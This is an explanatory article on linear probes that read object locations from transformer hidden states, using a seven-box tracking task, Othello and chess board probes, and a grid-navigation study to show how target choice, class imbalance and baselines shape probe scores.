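# Linear probes for object location in transformer hidden states: targets, class imbalance and chance baselines

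## What a location probe is, and the seven-box example

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. A location probe is a linear probe that predicts where an object is. For example, a language model processes a text about objects that go into boxes, come out and move between boxes. The probe then uses the model's activations to predict where the apple ends up.

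Such probes can provide evidence about whether a language model updates a record of where everything is with each sentence, or works out a location only when a question calls for it. A person who hears the text read aloud has to keep track along the way, while a person who has the page can wait for the question and then search. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, can also search the text, since it can look back at any earlier word in its input, as Kim and Schuster (2023) point out in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Success at the task therefore does not show which method a model uses.

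In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, two openly available models from Meta, to decide between the two accounts. They concluded in favour of the second. Their set-up is small enough to check by hand, and it involves nearly every choice that can distort a location probe's score.

### Hidden states and linear probes

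A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to every token's vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms what that one token already holds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, give the rule for layer ℓ, which without its normalisation steps comes to

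h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

The hidden state is this vector h for one token after one layer, also called the residual stream at that point. An input of 80 tokens to a model with 40 layers produces 3,200 hidden states, and a probe may be able to read the apple's location from only some of them. In the models discussed here, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens.

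Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer that takes readings at many places at once. For a fact with K possible values, or classes, the probe computes one score per class:

s = Wh + b.

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

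pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)).

The probe predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts W and b so that the probabilities fit the correct labels (the probe's target) as closely as possible, while the model stays frozen. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

Suppose that each hidden state has two numbers and that the apple can be in Box 1, in Box 2 or nowhere. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the constants are 0, 0 and 1. For the hidden state (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the probe predicts Box 1. For (−1, −1), the scores are −1, −1 and 3, and the probe predicts "nowhere" with probability 0.96. If we plot hidden states as points on a plane, the border between the Box 1 and Box 2 regions lies on the diagonal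 where the two numbers are equal. All borders of a linear probe are straight lines like this one, or flat surfaces when there are more dimensions.

That restriction limits what a probe can find. Suppose a model places the apple's hidden state at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the apple is in Box 1, and at (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is in Box 2. The product of the two numbers is positive for Box 1 and negative for Box 2, so the hidden state does encode the location. But no straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four points right. A low score therefore means that the information is either missing or present in a form the probe cannot read. Alain and Bengio make a similar point with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain the same information, but a person would not recognize the lion in them.

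The probe is linear because a more powerful classifier could learn to follow the boxes itself. A large enough network could do this from the words of the text alone, so its success would tell us little about the model under study. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this, although it has some.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed the box task after re-examining an earlier result. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had trained a probe on two language models that read about seven beakers of coloured liquid and instructions for pouring, mixing and draining. The probe gave the right contents for about 75% of the beakers. But each instruction affects at most two beakers, and 62.7% of the states the probe had to predict were the same as at the start. Many of the others were empty beakers, which can be predicted from an instruction to drain without any tracking. Kim and Schuster counted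 both kinds of case as trivial, and together they made up 87.6% of the total. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the rest.

The replacement has seven boxes and 100 everyday nouns, such as book, rock and brain. A program samples a starting arrangement, with at most three objects in a box, and then twelve random operations, each legal when it occurs. No operation simply empties a box, so no single word reveals the answer. After the description, and again after each operation, the model has to complete "Box N contains" for every box. That makes 7 × 13 = 91 queries per sequence.

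Tang and colleagues kept the 100 objects and seven boxes, numbering the boxes 0 to 6, but changed the wording. Kim and Schuster's description gives the box first and then its contents, while the new version always puts the object before its box number, as in "The apple is in Box 0". With this wording, a model can no longer answer by copying whatever followed the same words earlier in the text. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out of the boxes altogether, and MOVE transfers an object from one box to another. There is never more than one of each object, so each is in exactly one box or none.

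### The worked example

One text from their paper describes the seven boxes, then one operation of each kind, and ends with the query "Box 1 contains the". The table shows how the boxes' contents change over the course of the text.

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the description | apple | peach | clock, jar | television | brain | book | pin |
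| PUT watch, Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar | television | brain | book | pin |
| REMOVE jar, Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock | television | brain | book | pin |
| MOVE apple, Box 0 to Box 1 | (empty) | peach, watch, apple | clock | television | brain | book | pin |

Each row is a world, meaning one complete arrangement of objects in boxes, reached by one sequence of operations. The text mentions nine objects. The jar is gone by the end, which leaves eight in boxes, three of them in Box 1. Tang and colleagues train a separate probe for each of the 100 objects in the stock, including the 91 that this text never mentions. The rock is one of those 91, so the correct prediction from its probe is that the rock is absent.

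### Why not simply ask the model?

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, make almost no mistakes about where an object ended up in the short stories used in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026). Human readers under time pressure got 75% right when they had to recall the location unaided. But a model could correctly complete "Box 1 contains the" either by using a record it already held or by searching back through the text once the query named Box 1. Asking about the other six boxes does not distinguish these explanations, because the model could search again for each query. A probe can test for the pin's location before any query requires it.

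Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. In Tang and colleagues' test cases where one operation had affected the box in question, Llama-3.1-70B listed the box's contents exactly 28.8% of the time, and 91.3% of the time when two solved examples preceded the text. Without the examples, the model had less information about the form of the answer, though the boxes were no harder to follow. Drożdż and Heilbron found a similar gap in models not yet trained to follow instructions. These models scored at or below chance when they had to produce the location, but the larger ones usually gave the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

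That last result suggests reading the model's output probabilities as a step between asking and probing. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 conclusions to check against their premises, half of them valid and half made false by a single edit. The model answered yes every time. A linear probe on its hidden states scored the valid conclusion above the false one in 96% of all possible pairs. The model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked 89% of the pairs correctly, so the probe's advantage was seven points. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. *Inside-Out* (2025) similarly counts knowledge as hidden only if some function of the model's internals ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs.

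In the box task, the output scores after "Box 1 contains the" are for the next word, and so concern the contents of Box 1. They don't directly show where the pin is.

A probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found an example of this difference in *Slot Machines*. They had a model read descriptions of eight characters in a row, each with one trait. From a single hidden state, their linear probe could recover the traits of both the current character and the previous one. In their tests, the model used only the current-character records to answer questions such as who is tall, although the probe could read the previous-character records just as well. A successful location probe would likewise leave open whether the model uses the location information.

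### Recall, precision and prevalence

Suppose that a set of 100 probes, one per object, predicts which objects are in Box 1 in the worked example. The probes output yes for the peach, the watch, the clock and the jar, and no for the other 96 objects. They miss the apple and give two false positives, so 97 of the 100 answers are correct. This is no more accurate than answering no for every object, which also gets 97 right because Box 1 holds only three objects.

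Two other measures tell these cases apart. Recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds:

recall = true cases found / all true cases = 2/3, or 67%.

Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right:

precision = true cases found / all positive answers = 2/4, or 50%.

A probe that labels every object negative has zero recall, and its precision is undefined because it makes no positive predictions. Neither measure is enough alone. A probe that labels all 100 objects positive would have perfect recall but a precision of 3%.

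Prevalence is the share of examples that carry a given label in a given data set. In the worked example, with one example per object, it depends on the question:

| Question about each object | Yes | No | Prevalence of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention it? | 9 | 91 | 9% |
| Is it in any box at the end? | 8 | 92 | 8% |
| Is it in Box 1 at the end? | 3 | 97 | 3% |

Prevalence also depends on which objects are counted. Among the nine that the text mentions, the prevalence of "in Box 1" is 3 in 9, or 33%. Precision changes with prevalence even when the probe stays the same, so a precision figure means little without the prevalence. Suppose probes find 90% of the objects in Box 1 and wrongly place 10% of the others there. Over all 100 objects, the expected result is 2.7 correct positives and 9.7 false ones, for a precision of 22%. Over the nine mentioned objects, the same rates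 give only 0.6 false positives, and precision rises to 82%.

### The choices behind a score

The first step in building a location probe is to choose its target. Tang and colleagues used three: a global probe predicts which box an object is in, or "none"; a local probe predicts whether the object is in the box named in the query; and a mention probe predicts whether the object has been mentioned in the text. The second step is to choose which hidden state to read, by token and layer. They read the final "the" of the query and trained a separate probe at every layer.

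Seven queries about the same world share almost all of their text, so they provide much less evidence than seven unrelated texts would. The training loss, the penalty that the fitting procedure tries to reduce, also needs care. With 92 of 100 objects in no box, a probe can greatly reduce an ordinary loss just by learning to answer "none". The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret the result. Without any access to the model, picking one of the global probe's eight answers at random is right 12.5% of the time on average in the worked example, and always answering "none" is right 92% of the time.

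## Defining what the probe predicts

An experimenter can turn the question "Where is the apple?" into several different targets. The label can be a box number, a yes or no for the box in the query, or the contents of one square on a board. Each target tests a different claim about the model, and probes on the same hidden states can score high with one set of labels and low with another.

### Global, local and mention labels

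Tang and colleagues trained a global, a local and a mention probe for each of their 100 objects at every layer, or 300 probes per layer. The global label is the object's box at the end of the text, or "none". The local label is "yes" if that box is the one in the query, and the mention label is "yes" if the text names the object anywhere. The correct labels for the worked example, which asks about Box 1, are as follows.

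| Object | Global | Local | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| peach | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| watch | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| apple | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| clock | Box 2 | no | yes |
| television | Box 3 | no | yes |
| brain | Box 4 | no | yes |
| book | Box 5 | no | yes |
| pin | Box 6 | no | yes |
| jar | none | no | yes |
| rock, and 90 others | none | no | no |

The jar started in Box 2 and the rock never appeared, but they have the same global and local labels and differ only in their mention label.

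The global probe can use a softmax over eight classes because each object has exactly one location, counting "none" as a location. A softmax would not fit the reverse target, where one probe per box predicts the object inside, because a box can hold up to three objects.

Now suppose the same text ends with "Box 2 contains the". The global and mention labels stay the same for all 100 objects. Four local labels change, with the peach, the watch and the apple becoming "no" and the clock becoming "yes". Only the local target depends on the query, so Tang and colleagues could use the three targets to test whether the model keeps a running record or waits for the query.

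If the model keeps a running record of the boxes' contents, some hidden state of fixed size, such as the one for the final token, should contain the final contents of all seven boxes, whichever box the query names, and the global probes should succeed. If the model works out a box's contents only after the query names that box, the local probes should succeed and the global probes should fail, which is what Tang and colleagues found.

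The global probes would fail if the final hidden state contained almost nothing about the text apart from the queried box. The mention probes are a check for this. They scored well, so Tang and colleagues conclude that some information about the whole text reaches the final token, though not in a form organised by box.

### Why a linear probe cannot check for a match

The local target is not the easier of the two for a linear probe, even though it covers one box instead of seven. Suppose that the final hidden state contained a complete record of locations and, separately, the number of the queried box. Together these would determine the local label, but a linear probe could not compare them, because it can only add up contributions from different parts of the hidden state.

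Take the watch probe, and consider only Boxes 1 and 2. Let the location record contribute r₁ to the score for "yes" when the watch is in Box 1, and r₂ when it is in Box 2. Let the query contribute q₁ or q₂ in the same way, with any constant already included. A positive total means "yes". To be right in all four cases, the probe needs

r₁ + q₁ > 0 and r₂ + q₂ > 0, where the watch is in the queried box, and

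r₁ + q₂ < 0 and r₂ + q₁ < 0, where it is not.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives r₁ + r₂ + q₁ + q₂ > 0, and adding the two in the second gives r₁ + r₂ + q₁ + q₂ < 0. These results contradict each other, so the probe gets at most three of the four cases right, as in the earlier example with the apple's four hidden states.

Tang and colleagues don't make this argument, but it strengthens their reading of the local probes. A local probe that gets all four cases right shows that the model has already combined the watch's location with the query. A complete location record alongside the query number would not be enough. But a low local score would not show that the model lacks the contents of the queried box, because the model might hold them in a record that it has not yet compared with the query.

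### Which moment, and how much of the world

The labels above describe where objects are at the end of the text, but a target can refer to any moment. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at the final token to predict what the queried box contained earlier. In the worked example, one set of these probes should predict "yes" only for the peach, which was in Box 1 at the start, and another set only for the peach and the watch.

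If the model applied the operations in sequence across its layers, the probes for earlier states should reach their best accuracy in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues instead found that these probes peaked at about the same layers as the probe for the final state, but with lower accuracy. This is what one would expect if the probes were picking up the overlap between the labels.

Their incremental local probes use another target. Each operation phrase names a box, and the probe reads the hidden state of that box's number and predicts what the box contains at that point. "Put the watch into Box 1" gives "yes" for the peach and the watch. "Remove the jar from Box 2" gives "yes" for the clock alone. The MOVE phrase names two boxes, so it gives two examples. All 100 labels are "no" for Box 0, and the peach, the watch and the apple are "yes" for Box 1. This target tests a weaker claim than the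 global one, because a model could update each box where the text changes it without encoding the contents of all seven boxes in one hidden state.

Probe targets can also vary in how much of the world they describe. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) studies this with a planning task in which a language model moves objects between containers to reach a stated goal. Earlier work had mostly probed for the complete state of the world. The paper borrows from reinforcement learning a distinction between two kinds of simplified description. A general abstraction keeps the information needed to predict future states, while a goal-oriented abstraction keeps what is needed to choose the next actions towards the goal.

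Suppose the goal is to empty Box 2, which still contains the clock. A general abstraction must include the pin's location, because a later operation might move the pin. It can leave out the boxes' colours if no operation depends on them. A goal-oriented abstraction can also leave out the pin's location and keep only the fact that the clock is in Box 2.

Li, Cao and Cheung found that fine-tuning and more advanced pre-training both strengthened the models' tendency to maintain goal-oriented abstractions, at the expense of information needed to recover the full state. Such a model might do the task well but score badly on a probe for the complete state. Similarly, in the box task, completing "Box 1 contains the" requires no information about the other six boxes, so a model could answer every query correctly and still have a low global score.

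### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case of a change of labels reversing a conclusion comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on move lists from 20 million random games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model's only task was to predict a legal next move, and it failed just 0.01% of the time. To find out whether it represented the board internally, they trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with at least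 26.7% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded at the time that any internal board did not have a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the labels. At odd-numbered moves they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and at even-numbered moves they did the reverse. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model of the same size and got almost the same result. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer in each study.

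| Probe | Labels | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | – |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | – | 99.6% | 99.5% |

To see how this can happen, take an occupied square and suppose that the hidden state contains two numbers about it. The number m is 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The number t is 1 at odd moves and −1 at even moves. The colour then depends on both:

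| | mine (m = 1) | yours (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| odd move (t = 1) | black | white |
| even move (t = −1) | white | black |

A linear probe can separate "mine" from "yours" using m alone. Black corresponds to m × t = 1, so the two black cases lie at opposite corners of the table, and no straight line separates them from the white cases. This has the same structure as the matching problem, with the disc's owner and the turn in place of the watch's location and the query. A two-layer probe can compute m × t, which explains why it succeeded with the original labels.

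The hidden states did contain the absolute colours, in the sense that anyone who knows the move number can recover them. Swapping the linear probe's answers for "mine" and "yours" at every even move gives an equally accurate map of black and white discs, and the black-and-white linear probe lacked only this swap.

The failed probes' scores of 75% to 80% also look better than they are. A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones without any swap, and about 53% of the squares in Li, Hopkins and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time.

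Hazineh and colleagues point to the rules of the game to explain why the model tracks the owners of discs rather than their colours. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. The model predicts black's and white's moves in turn, so relative labels let it apply one rule throughout. The model's attention fits this explanation. In both follow-up studies, some attention heads (the units that bring in information from other tokens) attended only to one player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so their pattern alternated along the game.

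Relative labels have also worked in later research. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on several variants of Othello. In one, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and in another, the move tokens are scrambled. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate on each variant, including in models trained on two games at once.

Nanda and colleagues take their result as a general warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. Someone probing for distance would call this representation non-linear, but someone probing for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, would call it linear. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends partly on which labels the experimenter chooses.

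Box numbers are also labels that an experimenter picked. A low global score in the box task is evidence against a linear record of each object's box number at the final token, but it is weaker evidence against a record in some other form. For example, a model might represent that the watch and the peach are together without representing that they are in Box 1. A probe for that would instead have to predict whether two given objects share a box, and 100 objects form 4,950 pairs. Tang and colleagues did not train probes of this kind.

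### Chess, where absolute labels do better

Chess is a second, less clear-cut test of absolute and relative labels. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on the text of 16 million human games. The linear probes had 13 classes for each square, one for "empty" and six for each side's pieces. At the best layer, they classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer model and 99.1% for the 8-layer model.

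Karvonen adopted the "mine" and "yours" labels but trained two groups of 64 probes, one for positions at white's moves and one for positions at black's. "Mine" therefore always means white in the first group and black in the second. In the notation of the Othello example, t is constant within each group, so m × t is either m or −m, and a linear probe can read both. Absolute labels would have produced the same probes with the classes renamed. The result is good evidence that a linear probe can read the board once the turn is fixed, but it doesn't compare the two labellings.

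Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used absolute labels, so that a white knight has the same label whoever is to move. They trained models on six collections of chess games and describe their probes' accuracy as comparable to Karvonen's, and in some cases superior. Their figures support this only in part:

| How the probe and the model were trained | Accuracy over all squares, lowest to highest |
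|---|---|
| probe trained afterwards, on a frozen model | 82.4% to 97.3% |
| probe and model trained together | 97.9% to 100% |

Only models from the second row exceed Karvonen's 99.6%. Their training loss included the probe's errors, which pushed them to arrange their hidden states to suit absolute labels. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model encodes the board when it hasn't been trained to do so.

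The relevant comparison is with the frozen models, whose best score is about two points below Karvonen's. The labels may not explain this difference, because Balogh and Jelasity probe only the last layer, Karvonen reports the best of all layers, and the models also differ. Empty squares also inflate the 97.3% score. If we count only squares that hold a piece, or that the probe predicts hold one, the best frozen model reaches 92.6%. This is still far better than a linear probe could do if it had to guess the colour of each piece, which is roughly what happened in Othello.

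Neither chess paper explains why absolute labels work so much better here. One plausible reason is that chess pieces never change colour, so a model can store each piece's colour once, whereas an Othello disc may flip many times. If that is right, the success of relative labels in Othello will not carry over to every task. An experimenter who gets a low score should therefore try other labellings of the same facts before concluding that the model does not encode them linearly.

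### When the cell's coordinates are part of the input

The probes described so far predict different targets, but they all take only a hidden state as input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different form of probe. In this study, GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, steered an agent through a square grid with walls towards a goal. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token for each cell. The probe had to reconstruct the grid from a single hidden state near the end of the prompt.

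The target has five classes: agent, goal, wall, open and padding. Padding stands for positions outside the smaller grids, which allows one probe to serve all sizes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The Othello and chess probes have separate weights for each square. Arghal and colleagues instead trained one classifier for all cells and told it which cell to classify. Its input is the hidden state h joined to the cell's coordinates, which they write as [act, x, y]. An 11 by 11 grid thus yields 121 examples that share the same h and differ only in x and y. (They also upsampled the rarer classes in training.)

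On 11 by 11 grids, the linear version of this probe classified 39.1% of cells correctly, and a two-layer version with 1,024 hidden units classified 75.7% correctly. Across grid sizes, the two-layer version had a recall of 72% to 100% for the agent and 83% to 99% for the goal, but its precision was low because it also gave these labels to neighbouring cells. Arghal and colleagues take the gap in accuracy between the two versions as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

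The form of the linear probe suggests another explanation. The derivation that follows is an independent analysis of the design and does not come from their paper. In a linear probe with this input, every class has a score made up of a weighted sum of h, a weighted sum of the coordinates and a constant. If we subtract the score for "open" from the score for "agent", we get the log-odds between these two classes:

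log-odds = a·h + b·(x, y) + e.

Here a, b and e are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. Within one prompt, h is the same for every cell, so a·h shifts the log-odds of all cells by the same amount. For two cells P and Q, the difference in log-odds is b·(P − Q), which doesn't depend on h. The probe therefore ranks the cells in the same order for every prompt, from most to least likely to contain the agent, wherever the agent is.

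Suppose the agent is at P and Q is open in one grid, while the agent is at Q and P is open in another. Classifying every cell correctly requires higher log-odds at P than at Q in the first grid, and the opposite in the second. Since the order is fixed, the probe must misclassify at least one of the four cells, whatever information h contains. The same is true of any two classes that trade places between two grids, such as walls and open cells.

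The argument against the linear probe doesn't depend on how x and y are encoded, which the paper and its appendix don't specify. They could enter as two plain numbers or in some other encoding, such as a separate yes-or-no entry for every row and every column. With another encoding, b·(x, y) becomes some other function of the cell, but that function still doesn't involve h. The probability of "agent" also depends on the scores of all five classes, so a ranking of cells by that probability can shift somewhat from prompt to prompt. The conflict over the four cells remains, however, because the correct class must score higher than each of the other classes.

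An extreme case shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose that two entries of the hidden state, h₁ and h₂, are exactly the agent's column and row. No encoding of a position could be more linear than this. The linear probe with added coordinates would still fail in the way just described, because it would have to check whether (h₁, h₂) matches (x, y). A two-layer probe could compute

½ − |h₁ − x| − |h₂ − y|,

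which is positive at the agent's cell and negative everywhere else. Each absolute value takes two hidden units, so 4 of the 1,024 would be enough. The two-layer probe would locate the agent perfectly and the linear one would do badly, even though the encoding is linear.

If the coordinates enter as plain numbers, the linear probe also cannot distinguish the outer wall from an open centre, although this requires no information from the model. The sample grids in the prompt have walls along their edges. In an 11 by 11 grid with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 10, the centre cell (5, 5) lies halfway between the edge cells (0, 5) and (10, 5), so its log-odds of "wall" against "open" are the average of theirs. If the probe correctly assigns "wall" a higher probability than "open" at both edge cells, it must do the same at the centre, even if the centre is open. A two-layer probe can learn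 the outer wall from the coordinates alone, so some of its advantage may come from the shape of the grids rather than from GPT-OSS-20B.

The gap between 39.1% and 75.7% could appear whether or not the model's encoding is linear. Finding out whether it is linear requires a probe that is linear in the hidden state but can still treat each cell differently.

The most direct choice is one linear map per cell, as in the Othello and chess studies. Every cell i then has its own weights, and the log-odds become aᵢ·h + eᵢ. Different cells respond to different directions in the hidden state, so their order can change from one prompt to the next. The hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B have 2,880 entries, which gives the following sizes for an 11 by 11 grid:

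| Probe | Weights, without constants | Can the order of cells change with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| linear, coordinates added | 5 × 2,882 = 14,410 | no |
| one linear map per cell | 121 × 5 × 2,880 ≈ 1.7 million | yes |
| two-layer, coordinates added | 2,882 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 5 ≈ 3.0 million | yes |

The per-cell probe has far more weights than the linear probe in the study, though fewer than the two-layer one. Its main drawback is that examples from one cell do not help train the map for another. If the agent is equally likely to stand on any of the 81 cells inside the outer wall, each cell's map gets an example of "agent" in only one grid out of 81, on average.

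A bilinear probe is a compromise. It multiplies entries of the hidden state by numbers that describe the cell and then takes a weighted sum of the products. For any given cell it is still linear in h. In the extreme case above, a suitable score for "agent" would be

2x·h₁ + 2y·h₂ − x² − y².

This equals h₁² + h₂² minus the squared distance between the cell and the agent. Since h₁² + h₂² is the same for all cells in a prompt, the score is always highest at the agent's own cell. With the agent at (2, 5) and then at (8, 5), the scores are:

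| Agent's position | Score at (2, 5) | Score at (8, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 29 | −7 |
| (8, 5) | 53 | 89 |

When the agent moves, the bilinear score reverses the order of the two cells, which the probe with added coordinates could not do. Its peak is 29 in one grid and 89 in the other, so no single cut-off separates "agent" from "open" in every grid. It can identify the agent's most likely cell, but it can't label each cell separately. If the cell description has a separate yes-or-no entry for each of the 121 cells, the bilinear probe is equivalent to one linear map per cell.

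For the agent's position alone there is a simpler option, which is to drop the cells and let a linear probe predict the agent's column and row as two numbers. Arghal and colleagues did something close to this with another quantity. They trained probes, without added coordinates, to predict the number of steps from the agent to the goal. The linear and two-layer versions performed similarly:

| Hidden states | Average error, linear | Average error, two-layer | Variation explained, linear | Variation explained, two-layer |
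|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the model reasons | 3.40 steps | 3.16 steps | 42% | 40% |
| after the model reasons | 3.13 steps | 2.67 steps | 47% | 36% |

The two-layer probes had smaller average errors, while the linear ones explained slightly more of the variation in distance. Neither difference is comparable to the gap between 39.1% and 75.7%. Distance is a different target from the contents of a cell, so the model might still encode the map non-linearly. But the distance probes read only the hidden state, and the large gap appeared where the probe had to relate the hidden state to a cell's coordinates. We would expect this pattern if the form of the probe caused the gap. Training one linear map per cell on the same hidden states would test this directly.

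## Choosing the token and layer, and testing whether the model uses what is read there

A probe for the same target can score very differently at different tokens. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the hidden state for "watch" can reflect the whole description and the word "Put", but not the box number, because that comes later. A hidden state can contain information about later words only if the earlier text makes them predictable. One can check any probe by covering everything after the chosen token and asking whether a careful reader could already give the label.

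Tang and colleagues always put the object before the box number, so the hidden state for the last box number in a phrase can reflect the whole phrase. For the global and local probes, they chose the final "the" because the other query tokens and the full stop at the end of the last operation gave lower scores.

The best layer depends on the target too. In CodeLlama-13B, the local probes scored highest near the last layers, while the probes described next did best at about layers 5 to 10. In the grid study, Arghal and colleagues compared layers 7, 15 and 23, and their two-layer probe reconstructed 11 by 11 grids best from layer 15. (An experimenter who tries many layers and reports the best one also gains a little from luck.)

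### A probe for each object and box

To study how a model handles REMOVE, Tang and colleagues trained one ternary probe for every pair of an object and a box, or 7 × 100 = 700 probes. Each probe gives one of three answers about its pair: "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". It reads either the object token or the box-number token of a phrase, and its label concerns that phrase alone. The worked example gives labels such as these:

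| Phrase | Pair | Label | Can a reader who stops at the object tell "exists" from "removed"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the peach is in Box 1 | peach, Box 1 | exists | yes |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | watch, Box 1 | exists | yes |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | jar, Box 2 | removed | yes |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | apple, Box 0 | removed | not from this phrase |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | apple, Box 1 | exists | not from this phrase |

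In the REMOVE phrase, 699 of the 700 labels are "does not exist", so always predicting that label would be right 99.9% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore focus on accuracy for the pair the phrase names.

This solves one problem but makes scores at the object token easy to misread. When the model processes "watch", the box number has not yet appeared, so nothing in the hidden state singles out Box 1. All seven watch probes read that same state. If they all predict "exists", six are wrong, but the score counts only the probe for Box 1, which is right. High accuracy at the object token therefore shows that the hidden state reflects the kind of operation, but not that it reflects the box.

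### Why accuracy stops at about 84%

The program that generates the texts picks PUT, REMOVE and MOVE equally often. After "Put the watch" or "Remove the jar", the verb settles the choice between "exists" and "removed". After "Move the apple", the right answer is "removed" for the box that the apple leaves and "exists" for the box that it enters, and the phrase has not yet named either. A guess between the two is right half the time, so the expected error rate is

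1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

That leaves a maximum accuracy of about 83%. The best object-token probes on Llama-3.1-70B reached about 84%, and Tang and colleagues use this calculation to explain the plateau. The errors fit the explanation, since most also come from MOVE phrases in CodeLlama-13B.

The calculation counts one answer per operation and leaves out the description. Counting both boxes of a MOVE phrase would lower the ceiling, and counting the description would raise it. With both changes, a text with one object per box at the start and four operations of each kind has 7 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 23 answers. Eight are undecided, so we expect four errors and an accuracy of 83%, almost the same as the ceiling without the changes.

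The ceiling also assumes that the model doesn't use a running record of locations at the word "apple", though Tang and colleagues don't state this. In the worked example, the apple was in Box 0 before the move. Such a record could therefore be used to determine, before the phrase names any box, that the apple leaves Box 0 and that the label for that pair is "removed".

For every pair that the score counts, the correct label is "removed" if the object was in that box just before the phrase and "exists" if it was not. If the object token contained a linear record of the object's previous location, a probe could use that record to reach 100%. The plateau is therefore a small piece of evidence that the object token has no such record, in line with the low scores of the global probes.

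### Accuracy further into the text

At the box number, the phrase is nearly complete and MOVE causes no special difficulty. In both models, the ternary probes were more accurate there than at the object token. But in CodeLlama-13B, the accuracy of the box-number probes at layer 5 fell roughly linearly as the text went on. The object-token probes held steady, and without the MOVE phrases they were almost perfect throughout. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. Averaging over the whole text would hide this contrast, and testing on a short text would overstate how well the box-number probes work.

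Tang and colleagues also tested whether a later box number still reflects earlier phrases. They retrained the box-number probes with accumulated labels, so that a pair keeps its latest status until another operation changes it. By the end of "Remove the jar from Box 2", the text has named nine pairs. Eight should be labeled "exists" and one, the jar in Box 2, should be labeled "removed".

Accuracy over all pairs named so far was close to 0.33, the rate expected from random guessing among three classes. Always answering "exists" would get eight of these nine pairs right, so the probes had learned nothing useful about earlier phrases. The "removed" signal seems to stay within the phrase that creates it. If so, the model would have to collect these signals from many places in the text to list a box's contents once the query arrives.

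### Erasing what a probe reads

These results show where a linear probe can find the signal. Testing whether the model uses it there requires changing the hidden state and checking the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how much this impairs the model's behaviour. In their tests on the language model BERT, a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for the task.

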